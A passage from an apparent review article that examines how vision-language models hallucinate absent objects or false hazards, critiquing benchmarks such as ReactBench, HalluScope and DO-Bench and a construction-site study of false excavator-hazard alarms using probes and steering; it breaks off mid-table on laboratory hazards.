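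Even these differences may not all come from co-occurrence. A model that answers "yes" less often whenever a picture looks strange would also miss more contextual objects and report fewer absent ones, just as a co-occurrence prior would cause it to do. The painting can also damage the contextual object, because the researchers extended the painted area beyond the target's outline, and it may cover part of the skis. A useful control would replace the skier with another skier, using the same software, so that any change in the answers would come from the editing alone. Xu and colleagues report no such control, but their CLIP check is more informative than the one in BEAF. The painted region's score for the original object fell from 26.5 to 22.4, close to the 20.6 it had scored for the replacement object before that object was added, so little of the original seems to have remained.

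The results do not support Xu and colleagues' further suggestion that newer models can be markedly more susceptible than older ones, which they attribute to larger training sets. They base it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which missed 27.3% of the replacements, while the older LLaVA-NEXT-8B missed 6.8%. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B also missed 30.0% of the contextual objects in the unedited photographs, where the scene favours the right answer. It misses many objects of every kind, perhaps because it is biased towards answering "no". Comparisons between the original and edited pictures suggest that it is the less susceptible of the two models. When the target was replaced, its accuracy on contextual objects fell by 1.8 points, the smallest loss of any model, while LLaVA-NEXT-8B's fell by 4.5. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on absent objects rose by only 0.5 points, though it could have risen by at most 2.4.

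InternVL2.5-8B is a better example of the mirror error. It missed 29.3% of the replacements but only 11.1% of the contextual objects in unedited photographs. Poorly painted replacements are unlikely to be the main reason, since LLaVA-NEXT-8B recognised 93% of them. Of the seven open models compared, InternVL2.5-8B had the highest accuracy on POPE (88.7%) and the lowest on Causal-HalBench (78.8%). The weakness did not show up on POPE because its objects mostly suit their scenes.

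### Erasing one half of a familiar pair

*ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) returns to removing the object that the question is about, but it uses objects with a known partner. Its Relational Erasure task removes the wheels under a skateboard or the mustard on a hot dog, for example, and then tests models with questions about the missing object. The pairs come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects and relations. A pair qualified if it appeared in at least 50 images and at least one of its objects appeared with the other at least 20% of the time. This threshold is low, because it admits pairs in which each object usually appears without the other.

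The task has twelve questions about each of 1,595 images. Under standard prompting, Qwen3.5-27B answered 48.0% of the questions correctly and Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct answered 64.5%. These scores are much lower than those on POPE. They average over very different kinds of question, and the wording alone greatly changes the error rate, so the 48.0% does not mean that Qwen3.5-27B hallucinated the erased object in half of the images. The table shows how often the two models hallucinated on five of the twelve questions, using the hot dog without mustard as the example.

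| Question | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no: is there mustard, after a reminder that it is common on hot dogs | 22.2% | 9.8% |
| Open: describe what is on top of the bun | 67.0% | 60.2% |
| Open: what is the texture of the mustard | 92.0% | 61.6% |
| Open: is it mustard or a bicycle | 91.1% | 67.0% |
| Multiple choice: the texture of the mustard, with "there is no mustard" as an option | 18.5% | 13.6% |

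All five questions concern the same edited images, so neither leftover traces of the object nor the strength of the association between the paired objects can explain the differences in results. When asked about the absent mustard's texture, Qwen3.5-27B described it 92.0% of the time, but including "there is no mustard" among the answer choices reduced the error rate to 18.5%. The reminder about mustard was meant to mislead the models, but it raised average accuracy across models and formats from 57.8% to 69.3%, possibly because it hinted at a trick.

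Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on accuracy. It raised LLaVA-v1.6-7B's from 29.3% to 43.8% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 43.2% to 47.4%, but lowered Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct's from 64.5% to 58.9% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 48.0% to 46.4%. Results on the separate questions partly explain this. In all four Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models tested with and without reasoning, it reduced errors on the open question that presupposes the object but increased them on the yes/no question with the reminder. Qwen3.5-27B's error rate fell from 92.0% to 70.4% on the open question and rose from 22.2% to 33.2% on the yes/no question. Reasoning can help a model detect a false premise, but it also produces more text that can suggest the missing object. In one example, a model listed the telephone, monitor, desk and printer in an office, then described an erased laptop as being on the desk.

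Zhou and colleagues used a language model to sort the errors made during step-by-step reasoning into three types:

- Part-whole completion (26.9%): the model supplies a missing part of a visible object, such as the handle of a wok.
- Activity completion (33.2%): the model supplies something that an activity normally involves, such as a ball in the glove of a boy playing baseball.
- Scene completion (34.8%): the model supplies something that the setting suggests, such as the laptop in the office.

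The remaining 5.1% fitted none of these types. The types help describe the errors, but the percentages are not evidence that co-occurrence caused the errors. The language model was told that co-occurrence priors caused every error and was asked only which kind was responsible. The mix also varies widely between models. Scene completion accounts for 61% of LLaVA-OV-7B's errors but 26% of Qwen3.5-27B's, and the difference may partly reflect how each model words its reasoning.

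The design also leaves other explanations open. The researchers asked questions only about the edited images, so the results don't show whether a model recognised the object before it was removed. The task measures specificity but not sensitivity, so a model that denied the presence of every object would score very well. The researchers also didn't test erased objects that have no usual partner in the image. If models reported an erased traffic cone on a lawn as often as erased wheels under a skateboard, traces of the editing or a general tendency to accept whatever a question mentions would explain the errors better than co-occurrence.

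Human checks reduced the problem of traces. Annotators accepted only about 40% of the edited images, counting those for two related tasks, and a second review rejected fewer than 5% of the accepted ones. But the correct answers to what lies beneath the skateboard include "a slight shadow", so some accepted images still contain indirect evidence of the erased object.

The published scores of four models are also doubtful. Under standard prompting, each of the thirteen error rates listed for Qwen2.5VL-72B is 0.83 to 0.84 times the corresponding rate for Qwen2.5VL-7B, and each rate for InternVL2.5-26B is 1.07 times that for InternVL3-8B. Separate tests of different models would be very unlikely to give such constant ratios.

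### Comparing co-occurrence with presupposition

Both the hot dog and the wording of the texture question suggest mustard. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, tried to measure these two influences separately with a benchmark called HalluScope. They left the photographs unedited and varied the questions. This avoids traces of editing but requires comparing answers about different objects.

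In one photograph of a baseball game, there is a bat but no cap. To find the most plausible absent object, the researchers added up each candidate's PMI with the objects in the picture, and the cap had the highest total of those that their checks found to be absent. They then asked four questions:

- whether there is a baseball bat, which is present
- whether there is a statue, a random absent object
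- whether there is a baseball cap, a plausible absent object
- what logo appears on the batter's cap, which presupposes the cap

Each of the two subsets has 3,000 images. The table gives the share of correct answers on the subset whose candidate objects come from COCO's labels. An answer to the presupposing question is correct if it does not accept that the object is there.

| Model | Present | Random absent | Plausible absent | Presupposed |
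|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered accurately about present objects and random absent ones, so poor visual recognition is unlikely to explain most of its other errors. Its accuracy was 15.7 points lower for plausible absent objects than for random ones, and a further 16.7 points lower when the question presupposed the object. In four of the five models, this wording lowered accuracy more than the object's plausibility did. The exception was InternVL3.5-8B, where plausibility lowered accuracy by 29.2 points and the wording by another 23.3.

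Accepting a question's presupposition can be reasonable, because people seldom ask about the logo on a cap that does not exist. If they are ten times as likely to ask when there is a cap as when there is none, the question multiplies the odds of a cap by ten, as a clear view of it might. In this test the object is always missing, so the wording always misleads. A model that relies on the wording here may still do well with questions asked in good faith.

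The comparison lacks a question that presupposes a random absent object, such as one about what the statue is made of. Without it, nobody can tell whether the wording would have misled the models on its own or mainly adds to an expectation that the scene had already created. The format also differs, because the first three are yes-or-no questions and the last is open-ended. ReactBench's mustard questions suggest that format matters, since a multiple-choice format that allowed the models to reject the premise removed most of the errors.

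Khayatan and colleagues had a language model, GPT5-mini, judge the open answers and instructed it to treat ambiguous ones as not claiming the object. Vague replies therefore count as correct, so the tested models may accept false premises more often than the table shows.

Labelling errors, by contrast, could make the effect of co-occurrence look larger than it is. An object detector, Grounding DINO, checked whether each candidate object was in the picture. If it found no match, the researchers labelled the object absent, and if it was unsure, Qwen2-VL-7B decided. A photo of a baseball game is much more likely to contain a small cap that the detector overlooks than an overlooked statue, and a model that correctly reports the cap would be marked wrong. Qwen2-VL-7B, which has the best score on plausible absent objects, also has an unfair advantage because it helped to produce the labels.

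Despite these problems, further evidence suggests that the two kinds of error are distinct. The researchers' training method, HalluVL-DPO, greatly reduced Qwen2-VL-7B's errors on presupposing questions but did not reduce its errors on plausible absent objects.

### Editing the image and the wording together

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied both the images and the wording of the questions in *DO-Bench*. They generated 124 scenes, each containing one object that does not belong there, and then erased one object that does belong from each scene. A kitchen might have a trumpet on the worktop and no kettle. Neutral questions about the two objects can show both whether a model misses the trumpet and whether it reports a kettle.

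The researchers then put a misleading statement before the question about the out-of-place object. The user first suspects, then believes and finally is certain that it is not there. Only the expression of certainty changes, so a rise in the error rate from one version to the next must come from the wording. They apply the same scale of pressure to the absent object and combine the results in one score:

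PriorRobust = 100 × (1 − ½(A + B))

A is the average rate of missing the present object as the pressure rises, and B is the average rate of reporting the absent one, both from 0 to 1. The score's name is misleading here because the score mainly reflects resistance to what the user says, while a co-occurrence prior would show most clearly in the neutral questions.

To test whether models missed the out-of-place object because they couldn't see it well enough, the researchers cropped the picture to the object and its neighbours, and then to the object alone. If a model misses the trumpet in the full picture but finds it in the crop, they conclude that the full picture gave the model too little visual evidence. But cropping also removes the kitchen, which gave the model a reason not to expect a trumpet. A better control would enlarge the trumpet and keep the kitchen in view.

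LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 78.3 for recognising the cropped objects, compared with 67.9 for the 7B version, but it was less robust to misleading statements, with a PriorRobust score of 14.0 against 21.8. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that, across all the models, larger ones recognised more objects in the crops but were not consistently better at resisting misleading statements.

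Most of the other results come from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, or from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024. Their error rates are a poor guide to those of the leading models of late 2026. A test that replaces one companion object at a time and controls for the effects of editing would help show how many of the leading models' remaining errors come from co-occurrence.

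## Why models report danger when a worker and an excavator share a scene

The tests described so far cover objects that may be missing from a picture, but a model can also report a false danger between two objects that are both there. An excavator's arm and bucket sweep a wide circle and can kill a worker who stands inside it. A worker well outside the circle is safe, but a model that associates workers and excavators with accidents may report a hazard anyway.

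False warnings of this kind are common. Chen and Zou (2025), in *Are Large Pre-trained Vision Language Models Effective Construction Safety Inspectors?*, labelled 10,013 construction-site photographs for breaches of four safety rules. The fourth rule bars workers from the operator's blind spot and from the reach of an excavator that is running or has an operator inside. In about 3,000 test photographs, a GPT-4 model found 21 of roughly 25 breaches of this rule, but only 3.7% of its warnings were right, which means about 550 were false. Graduate students in civil engineering found 65% of the breaches, and 81% of their warnings were right.

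### Three explanations for a false alarm

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, compared three explanations for why a VLM might report a hazard when the worker is far from the machine:

- The model does not recognise the worker or the excavator. It should then mostly miss real hazards, because a model that overlooks the worker has no reason to give a warning.
- The model recognises both but does not register the distance between them. Moving the worker should then have no consistent effect on its answers.
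- The model registers the distance, but an association between workers, excavators and danger outweighs it. Moving the worker should then make the answer "hazard" more or less probable, often without changing which answer wins.

The remedy depends on the cause of the error. Sharper images would help a model that overlooks workers, and training on spatial relations would help one that does not register how far the worker is from the excavator. Neither would help much if the model registers the distance but gives it too little weight.

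Zhou tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B (Qwen and InternVL for short). Both are small open models from 2025.

### The same worker, near and far

The experiment starts from 723 of Chen and Zou's photographs that show both a worker and an excavator. Software cut one worker out of each photograph, erased everyone in it and filled in the gaps. It then pasted the same worker back into the empty scene twice, once near the excavator and once far away. The distance measure was:

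d = distance between the centres of the worker and the excavator / √(area of the excavator)

Both quantities come from boxes drawn around the worker and the excavator in the picture, so a d of 2 means they are roughly two excavator-sizes apart. The median d was 0.79 for near images and 2.23 for far ones, and the largest d was 20.6.

The worker appeared at about the same height in both pictures. This matters because farther objects usually appear higher in a photograph, and *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) found that VLMs judge distance much less accurately when the farther object is lower.

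Zhou generated 500 pairs and accepted 80. In 315 of the rejected pairs, the worker was too small to identify, so the software pasted in a larger version, and 271 of these repaired pairs passed. That makes 351 pairs, but the paper reports and analyses 355. The difference is too small to affect the results much. The empty scenes served as a third version of each picture.

For every image, the model was asked the same question, whether "the visible worker" was inside the excavator's operating zone or close enough to it for a hazard to be present, and had to answer HAZARD or SAFE. The correct answer was HAZARD for the near images and SAFE for the far ones and the empty scenes.

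### What the models answered

Qwen labeled 84.5% of the near images hazardous, but also 74.1% of the far ones. It classified both images correctly in only 47 of the 355 pairs and labeled both HAZARD in 253. InternVL labeled all 710 images HAZARD, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

False alarms were only slightly less common at greater distances. Zhou divided the far images into four equal groups, from nearest to farthest, and Qwen labeled 78%, 79%, 74% and 66% of the images in them hazardous. In the farthest group, the worker was at least 3.5 excavator-sizes away. Therefore, borderline cases where a careful inspector might also give a warning cannot explain most of the errors.

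The distance had some effect on the models' output. Qwen gave HAZARD a higher probability for the near image than for the far one in 79% of pairs, and InternVL favoured HAZARD more strongly for the near image in 73%. If moving the worker had no consistent effect, both figures would be about 50%.

Erasing the worker had a much larger effect on Qwen. It called only 11% of the empty scenes hazardous, compared with 76% of the far images, so it did not answer HAZARD to every picture of an excavator. (The 76% counts Qwen's written answers, while the 74% above comes from the probabilities it gave to the two words.) Qwen also reported a hazard in only 2% of 50 unedited photographs that showed a worker but no excavator. Both objects therefore seem to contribute to its false alarms.

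The experiment does not control for the effect of pasting. The empty scenes contain the same erasures as the other two versions but no pasted figure, so pasting could account for part of the difference. Pasting a traffic cone into the empty scenes would show how much.

InternVL, by contrast, classified every empty scene as hazardous, as well as 92% of unedited photographs with an excavator but no worker and 52% of those with a worker but no excavator. Its false alarms therefore did not require the two objects to appear together. It may tend to answer HAZARD to this question whatever the picture shows.

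### An offset and a shift

Zhou used a score, S, to measure how strongly a model favours HAZARD. It is the natural logarithm of the odds of HAZARD against SAFE, so the model answers HAZARD when the score is above zero. The paper divides it into three parts:

S = b + Δr + ε

Here r is 0 for a far image and 1 for a near one. The offset b is the average score of the far images, Δ is the average rise in the score when the worker moves near, and ε is all other variation in score between images.

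For Qwen, b was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62. A far image with the average score has odds of e^0.68, or about 2 to 1 in favour of HAZARD (a probability of 66%). Moving the worker near the excavator raises the score to 0.68 + 0.62 = 1.30, or odds of 3.7 to 1 (79%). The score rises, as it should, but the answer is HAZARD both times. To get both images right, the model would need a score below zero for the far one and above zero for the near one.

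For InternVL, b was 8.03 and Δ was 1.03, so the odds in favour of HAZARD were about 3,000 to 1 for an average far image and 8,600 to 1 for an average near one. Moving the worker closer almost tripled the odds, but they heavily favoured HAZARD at both distances. The ratio b/Δ, which Zhou calls the prior dominance index, is 1.1 for Qwen and 7.8 for InternVL.

The formula resembles Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, where multiplication becomes addition, but the offset b is not a Bayesian prior. The model produces the score after receiving a picture of a distant worker, and the distance should already have lowered the score. The offset therefore combines the effects of the question's wording, the setting, the worker's presence and any failure to respond to the distance. The models plausibly learned the association from co-occurrence, but this is an inference, because Zhou did not measure how often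 workers, excavators and danger appear together in either model's training data.

Removing the constant offset from Qwen's scores would not correct all its answers. Subtracting 0.99 from every score would put the average far image at −0.31 and the average near image at +0.31, but many images would still be on the wrong side of zero because the scores vary so much from scene to scene.

AUROC measures the size of this second problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen near image scores higher than a randomly chosen far one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. Qwen's AUROC was 0.68. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.9, which is larger than the shift of 0.62. Qwen's scores were therefore both too high and too weakly dependent on distance, and only the first is a calibration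 problem.

### Presence compared with position

The empty scenes make it possible to divide the offset further. These are the average scores for the three versions, using a slightly simplified score for Qwen:

| Version of the scene | Qwen | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No worker | −0.79 | 4.77 |
| Worker far away | 0.69 | 8.03 |
| Worker near | 1.31 | 9.06 |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score by 1.48, and moving the worker closer raised it by another 0.62, so the worker's presence had 2.4 times as much effect as the worker's position. For InternVL the increases were 3.26 and 1.03, a ratio of 3.2. More than half of InternVL's offset (4.77 of 8.03) was present before a worker was added.

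A model that answers every question correctly can have a ratio above 1, which Zhou treats as a sign that co-occurrence overrides position. Suppose an inspector puts the probability of a hazard at 1 in 10,000 when there is no worker, 10% when the worker is far away and 90% when the worker is near. In log-odds these are −9.2, −2.2 and 2.2. Presence adds 7.0 and position adds 4.4, a ratio of 1.6, although the inspector would give the right answer in all three cases. The worker's presence should have a large effect because nobody can be struck if nobody is there. The evidence of error is the average score for a distant worker, which is above zero.

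Qwen's answers followed the opposite pattern in unedited photographs. Zhou collected 50 of an excavator alone, 50 with a distant worker and 50 with a worker close to the machine. Qwen called 34% of the first group hazardous, 48% of the second and 98% of the third. The rate differed more between distant and close workers (50 points) than between no worker and a distant one (14 points). This comparison is less controlled, because the groups show different sites and the distant workers were at least 3.6 excavator-sizes away. Still, it suggests that position affects Qwen's answers more in ordinary photographs than in the edited pairs.

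### Reading the distance from the model's internal states

To test whether the models encoded the distance, Zhou trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' activations. Each probe learned to tell near images from far ones on four fifths of the pairs and was tested on the rest. Both images in a pair stayed in the same group, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing a scene.

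The best probe for Qwen used the 21st of its 28 language layers and had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for Qwen's own answers. For InternVL, the AUROC was 0.91 for the probe and 0.63 for the answers. Both models therefore contained information that separates near from far images, but their answers reflected little of it.

Studies of other tasks have found similar gaps:

- Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked which of two objects was closer in computer-generated scenes where the closer one appeared higher in the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B, a later model in the same family, answered correctly in 42.8% of cases, while a probe of its representations of the two objects was right in 99.0%.
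- Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten VLMs on pictures such as a blue banana. Probes could read the true colour almost equally well whether a model answered "blue" or "yellow".
- *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures that show an unusual number of something. In 62.5% of the cases where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the usual number, a probe had favoured the correct one at an intermediate layer.

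These results make it more plausible that the distance was encoded but outweighed. However, *From Perception to Integration* (2026) points out that being able to read information out of a model does not establish that the model will use it. Zhou's probe also had an advantage over the models, because it was trained on hundreds of labelled examples that showed where the study drew the line between near and far, while the models were given only the question.

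The probe may have detected whether the worker was near the edge of the picture, rather than how far the worker was from the excavator. The original placement rule put the far worker at the farthest permitted position, which will often be close to the edge. Keeping the worker's height constant does not remove this cue. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models represent where objects are before they encode how the objects relate, so detecting the worker's position would not be enough to show that a model relates the worker to the excavator. A useful control would keep the worker in one place and move the excavator.

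### Did Qwen recognise the worker?

Zhou rejects poor recognition as the main cause, partly because probes detected both objects almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00 for workers and 0.999 for excavators. But the training photographs with no excavator came from a different collection from those that showed both objects, and so, it seems, did those with no worker. The probes could have learned to recognise the collection instead of the object.

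When asked directly, Qwen confirmed the excavator in 98.2% of the edited images. It confirmed the worker in 68.7% of the near images and only 54.6% of the far ones. It called about 76% of the far images hazardous, so in at least a fifth of them it reported a hazard to a worker whose presence it did not confirm.

Zhou argues that a missed worker cannot explain a false alarm, since there is no reason for a warning if the model sees no worker. The wording of the question weakens this argument, because "the visible worker" presupposes that there is one. The wording rarely caused a false alarm on its own, since the rate for empty scenes was only 11%. But it may have had more influence when Qwen could partly make out a small figure and could not tell exactly where it stood. Comparing the false-alarm rates for workers that Qwen did and did not confirm would help to settle this.

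In another test, Zhou blanked out words in the question by setting the numbers that represent them to zero. Blanking "visible worker" raised the share of far images that Qwen falsely called hazardous from 88.2% to 98.6%. The starting rate was higher than before because this test used smaller images and a longer prompt. Blanking every word that described the task raised the average far score from 1.03 to 4.15.

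Qwen seems to default to HAZARD when the question makes little sense. This does not show how it would answer a clear, neutral question, such as whether there is a worker and, if so, how far away. The study used only one wording, and wording changed error rates severalfold on the mustard questions in ReactBench.

### Removing parts of the model

If a few components caused the false alarms, disabling them should lower the danger scores for far images without changing those for near images. Qwen's language model has 784 attention heads. Zhou first disabled the eight whose attention to the image differed most reliably between near and far images. This reduced the difference between near and far scores by about 11% and left the far scores almost unchanged. These heads therefore helped Qwen respond to distance but did not cause the false alarms.

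Disabling the heads that one search associated with the false alarms raised specificity by 14.9 points but lowered sensitivity by 10.1 points. Raising the score needed for a HAZARD answer has the same effect without changing the model. A second search excluded heads that respond to distance or influence answers in general. Disabling the heads it selected lowered Qwen's specificity by 5.6 points and changed none of InternVL's answers.

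Individual neurons did no better. Across 101 tests on Qwen, disabling neurons changed specificity by between −4.8 and +5.1 points, and no neuron in either model met the study's criteria. (The paper lists seven criteria for a component but scores the heads out of eight.)

Zhou may be right to conclude that the offset is spread across the model, but failed attempts to remove it are weak evidence for this. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked the direct route from the image to the final position in Qwen3-VL-4B, and accuracy hardly changed because image information could still reach that position through the words of the question. A component can therefore contribute to an error even if disabling it makes no difference.

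### Simple steering

Steering leaves every component in place and adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state. Zhou compared Qwen's internal state for far images it classified as hazardous with its state for far images it classified as safe. The average difference between the two is a "false-alarm direction". When the intervention shifted the state for new images in the opposite direction, specificity rose by 0.3 points.

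The intervention may have failed because Zhou changed the state only at the last position of the input, from which the model produces its answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues swapped internal states between pictures of normally and unusually coloured objects. Swapping at the last position changed at most 1% of answers, while swapping at all positions changed 60% to 84%.

However, they made the swap around the middle of the network, possibly before most of the relevant information had reached the last position. Zhou steered in later layers. When the study swapped the last-position states of near and far images at layer 26, the difference between their scores reversed completely, so the last position did carry the relevant information.

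The direction is a more likely reason. A probe could separate Qwen's false alarms from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80, but pushing along the corresponding direction hardly changed the answers. The probe detected information that does not control the answer, and the same could be true of the distance probe.

An intervention can also change the scores without changing any answers. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, changed InternVL3-8B's internal representation of an object's position. When the prompt asked the model to think step by step, this raised the score for the corresponding answer, but not enough for the model to choose it.

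### Steering only when the worker seems far away

The most successful method used the distance probe to decide when to intervene. Zhou looked for a direction in Qwen's last-position state that predicted high scores on far images, after removing the parts related to distance, recognition of the two objects and answer choice in general. The intervention pushed against this direction only when the probe classed an image as far, which meant a probability of a near worker below 25%.

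| Method, applied to Qwen | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 21.7% | 85.6% |
| Gated steering, normal strength | 29.9% | 84.2% |
| Gated steering, double strength | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Same steering on every image, double strength | 70.1% | 57.4% |
| Higher threshold for HAZARD | 35.5% | 77.5% |

The headline result, a rise in specificity from 0.36 to 0.58, compares the higher threshold with gated steering at double strength. The comparison is fair because both have a sensitivity of 77.5%, but Qwen's original specificity was only 0.22. Qwen originally cleared 77 of the 355 far images, compared with 126 at the higher threshold and 204 with gated steering. Each method also made Qwen miss about 29 more near images than it originally did.

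The gain is real, but it may reflect the probe's accuracy more than anything about Qwen. The gate is an external classifier that learned the correct labels from other pairs. On its own, the classifier's sensitivity and specificity averaged 75%, compared with 67.5% for gated steering. Adding a fairly accurate classifier to a poor one will usually improve the result, whatever caused the poor one's errors. A simpler comparison would raise the threshold only for images that the probe classifies as "far". If that worked equally well, the steering would add nothing.

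Steering did not change any of InternVL's answers at any strength. Zhou scaled the interventions to the normal variation in the model's internal state, which made them too small to overcome an offset of about 8. InternVL's distance probe was the more accurate of the two, averaging 83% across sensitivity and specificity, so a clearer distance signal did not lead to better answers.

Zou and Marttinen provide better evidence that a model's own signal can correct its answers. They strengthened the depth signal in the representations of the two objects instead of at the last position, basing the direction of each change on what the model had already encoded about that picture. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4% in computer-generated scenes where the closer object appeared higher, and from 75.0% to 80.6% in similar real photographs. But Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on the real photographs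 fell from 52.8% to 47.2%.

### Results on unedited photographs

Zhou also tested Qwen on 140 unedited photographs from Chen and Zou's collection. All of them showed a worker and an excavator, and half showed a breach of the excavator rule. Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 breaches, a sensitivity of 92.9%, but cleared only 8 of the 70 other photographs, a specificity of 11.4%. A monitoring system that performed like this would send warnings about most routine work near machines. Qwen's scores had an AUROC of 0.56, slightly better than chance.

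Tests can hide this weakness when many of their safe pictures lack one of the objects. GPT-4 gave roughly 550 false warnings for the same rule, but its specificity was still about 82% because most of Chen and Zou's test photographs gave it little reason to warn about an excavator. This comparison is rough because the two models differ.

The 11.4% figure probably exaggerates Qwen's errors. Zhou describes the rule as one about workers inside the excavator's operating radius, but a violation also requires that the worker be in a blind spot and the machine be running or occupied. The question to Qwen mentioned neither condition. A photograph of someone standing beside a parked, empty excavator would count as safe, although HAZARD is a reasonable answer to the question. Qwen flagged 48% of the photographs chosen because the worker was far away, compared with 89% of the 70 compliant photographs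 here. Many of its 62 false alarms may therefore involve workers fairly close to a machine.

The distance probe failed on these photographs, with an AUROC of 0.52, so the gated correction would not work on them in its present form. The cause of the false alarms in real photographs also remains unknown. Qwen may not have registered the distance, or the probe may have failed to detect it because it was trained on single, upright, pasted workers, while these photographs show several people, partly hidden, from many angles. When Zou and Marttinen trained probes on real photographs, the probes identified the closer of two objects with 83% to 92% accuracy in Qwen3-VL-8B. The obvious next test would be a distance probe trained on photographs of real construction sites.

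Zhou also reports that a broader probe for dangerous-looking scenes worked well on these photographs, with an AUROC of 0.79. That score is probably too high, because the test used all 70 of the collection's photographs that break the rule, and about 50 of them were also in the probe's training set.

### A false relation between real objects

The worker and the excavator are both present in the far images, but the model falsely reports that the worker is within the machine's reach. This is an error about the relation between the two rather than an object hallucination. It is closer to the errors that Wu and colleagues studied, such as reporting that someone is riding a bike when the person is walking beside it.

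Hallucinated objects and false hazards need different checks. If a model reports a kettle that is not there, an object detector can search the worktop and find none. If the model reports a false hazard, the detector will find both the worker and the excavator, which may seem to confirm the warning. A useful check has to measure the distance between them on the ground, which can differ greatly from the distance in the image.

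False hazards are also harder to identify than false objects. A kettle is either in the room or not, but whether a worker is in danger depends on what distance is safe, whether the engine is running and where the operator is looking. A still photograph may show none of this. A model might also give a warning when it assigns a low probability to an accident, because missing a real hazard is worse than raising a false alarm. The scores in this study cannot distinguish these precautionary warnings from cases where the model wrongly classifies the worker as in danger.

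Zhou recommends basing the decision on measured distance, or training models on both safe and unsafe scenes in which workers and machines appear together. Zhou also argues that better object recognition is unlikely to reduce the false alarms. That conclusion is premature for Qwen, which failed to confirm the worker in almost half of the far images.

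## False hazard warnings in homes, laboratories and traffic, and what they cost

In tests outside construction, VLMs often warn needlessly when a safe picture contains something dramatic, such as flames, and often miss dangers in scenes that look orderly. Most of these tests cannot show whether co-occurrence causes the errors, because they do not move or erase one object and leave the rest of the picture unchanged, as Zhou did with the worker.

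### Emergencies and harmless scenes that resemble them

Choi, Lee and Song (2025), in *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, made 100 pairs of synthetic images, each matching an emergency with a similar but safe scene. For example, a person who needs CPR is paired with a training mannequin. They asked 17 VLMs whether each scene appeared dangerous or safe. The models recognised 70% to 100% of the emergencies, but they also called 31% to 96% of the safe scenes dangerous.

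The published precision (the share of warnings that were right) and sensitivity imply false-alarm rates of 54% for GPT-4o, 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 66% for Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's text gives 38% to 42% for these models, which doesn't match its results table. Rates calculated from the table do match the paper's overall range of 31% to 96%, so the higher figures are probably right. Four models were also tested on 25 pairs of real photographs, with false-alarm rates between 44% and 76%.

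Choi and colleagues sorted the errors into two kinds. In 88% to 98% of them, the model recognised what was in the picture but exaggerated the risk, such as by warning that a child's shirt could cause choking. In the rest, it misperceived something, for example mistaking ketchup for blood. Misperception was the main problem in the seven safe images that all 17 models got wrong, one of which showed a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen.

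They suggest two reasons for the exaggeration. Training pictures may mostly show fire and floods as real disasters, which would create a co-occurrence prior. Safety training may also penalize missed dangers more than false alarms, which would make a model cautious about everything. The test cannot separate these explanations, but erasing the flames from the safe scenes would help, because a generally cautious model would keep warning and one reacting to the flames would stop.

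A third possibility is that models mistake unusual things for dangerous ones. Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, labelled 610 images separately for physical hazards and for things that were out of place, and found that VLMs often confused the two. This differs from a co-occurrence prior because an unusual combination of objects sets off the warning.

The prompt also affects how often a model gives false warnings. When Indukuri and colleagues led GPT-4.1 through the task step by step, it flagged 97% of the hazards, and 71% of its warnings were right. When they gave it four labelled examples instead, it flagged 90% of the hazards, and 80% of its warnings were right. With equal numbers of images with and without a hazard, this means that false alarms fell from about 40% of the hazard-free images to about 23%.

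Choi and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they told four models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk. The models gave fewer false alarms but missed more emergencies. When the researchers changed the score needed for a warning, InternVL3-8B's false alarms fell from 31% to about 18%, while its misses rose from 20% to 37%. These results seem to contradict their conclusion that false alarms still dominated after the change.

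### Laboratories

In laboratories, the main problem was missed hazards. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLMs on 1,207 synthetic images, 37% of which showed a hazard such as a chemical spill or missing eye protection. From the image alone, five of the seven models missed about half the hazards or more. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro did much better, but they may have had an advantage because the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to decide which images to keep.

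The researchers then tried scene graphs, which are structured lists of the objects in a scene, their states and the relations between them. In some tests the model wrote its own graph from the image before judging the scene, and in others it received a correct graph instead of the image. The table shows the share of hazards flagged, then the approximate false-alarm rate, calculated from the published precision and the share of hazardous images.

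| Input | Qwen3-VL-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Medium 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 52%, 1% | 47%, 2% | 44%, under 1% |
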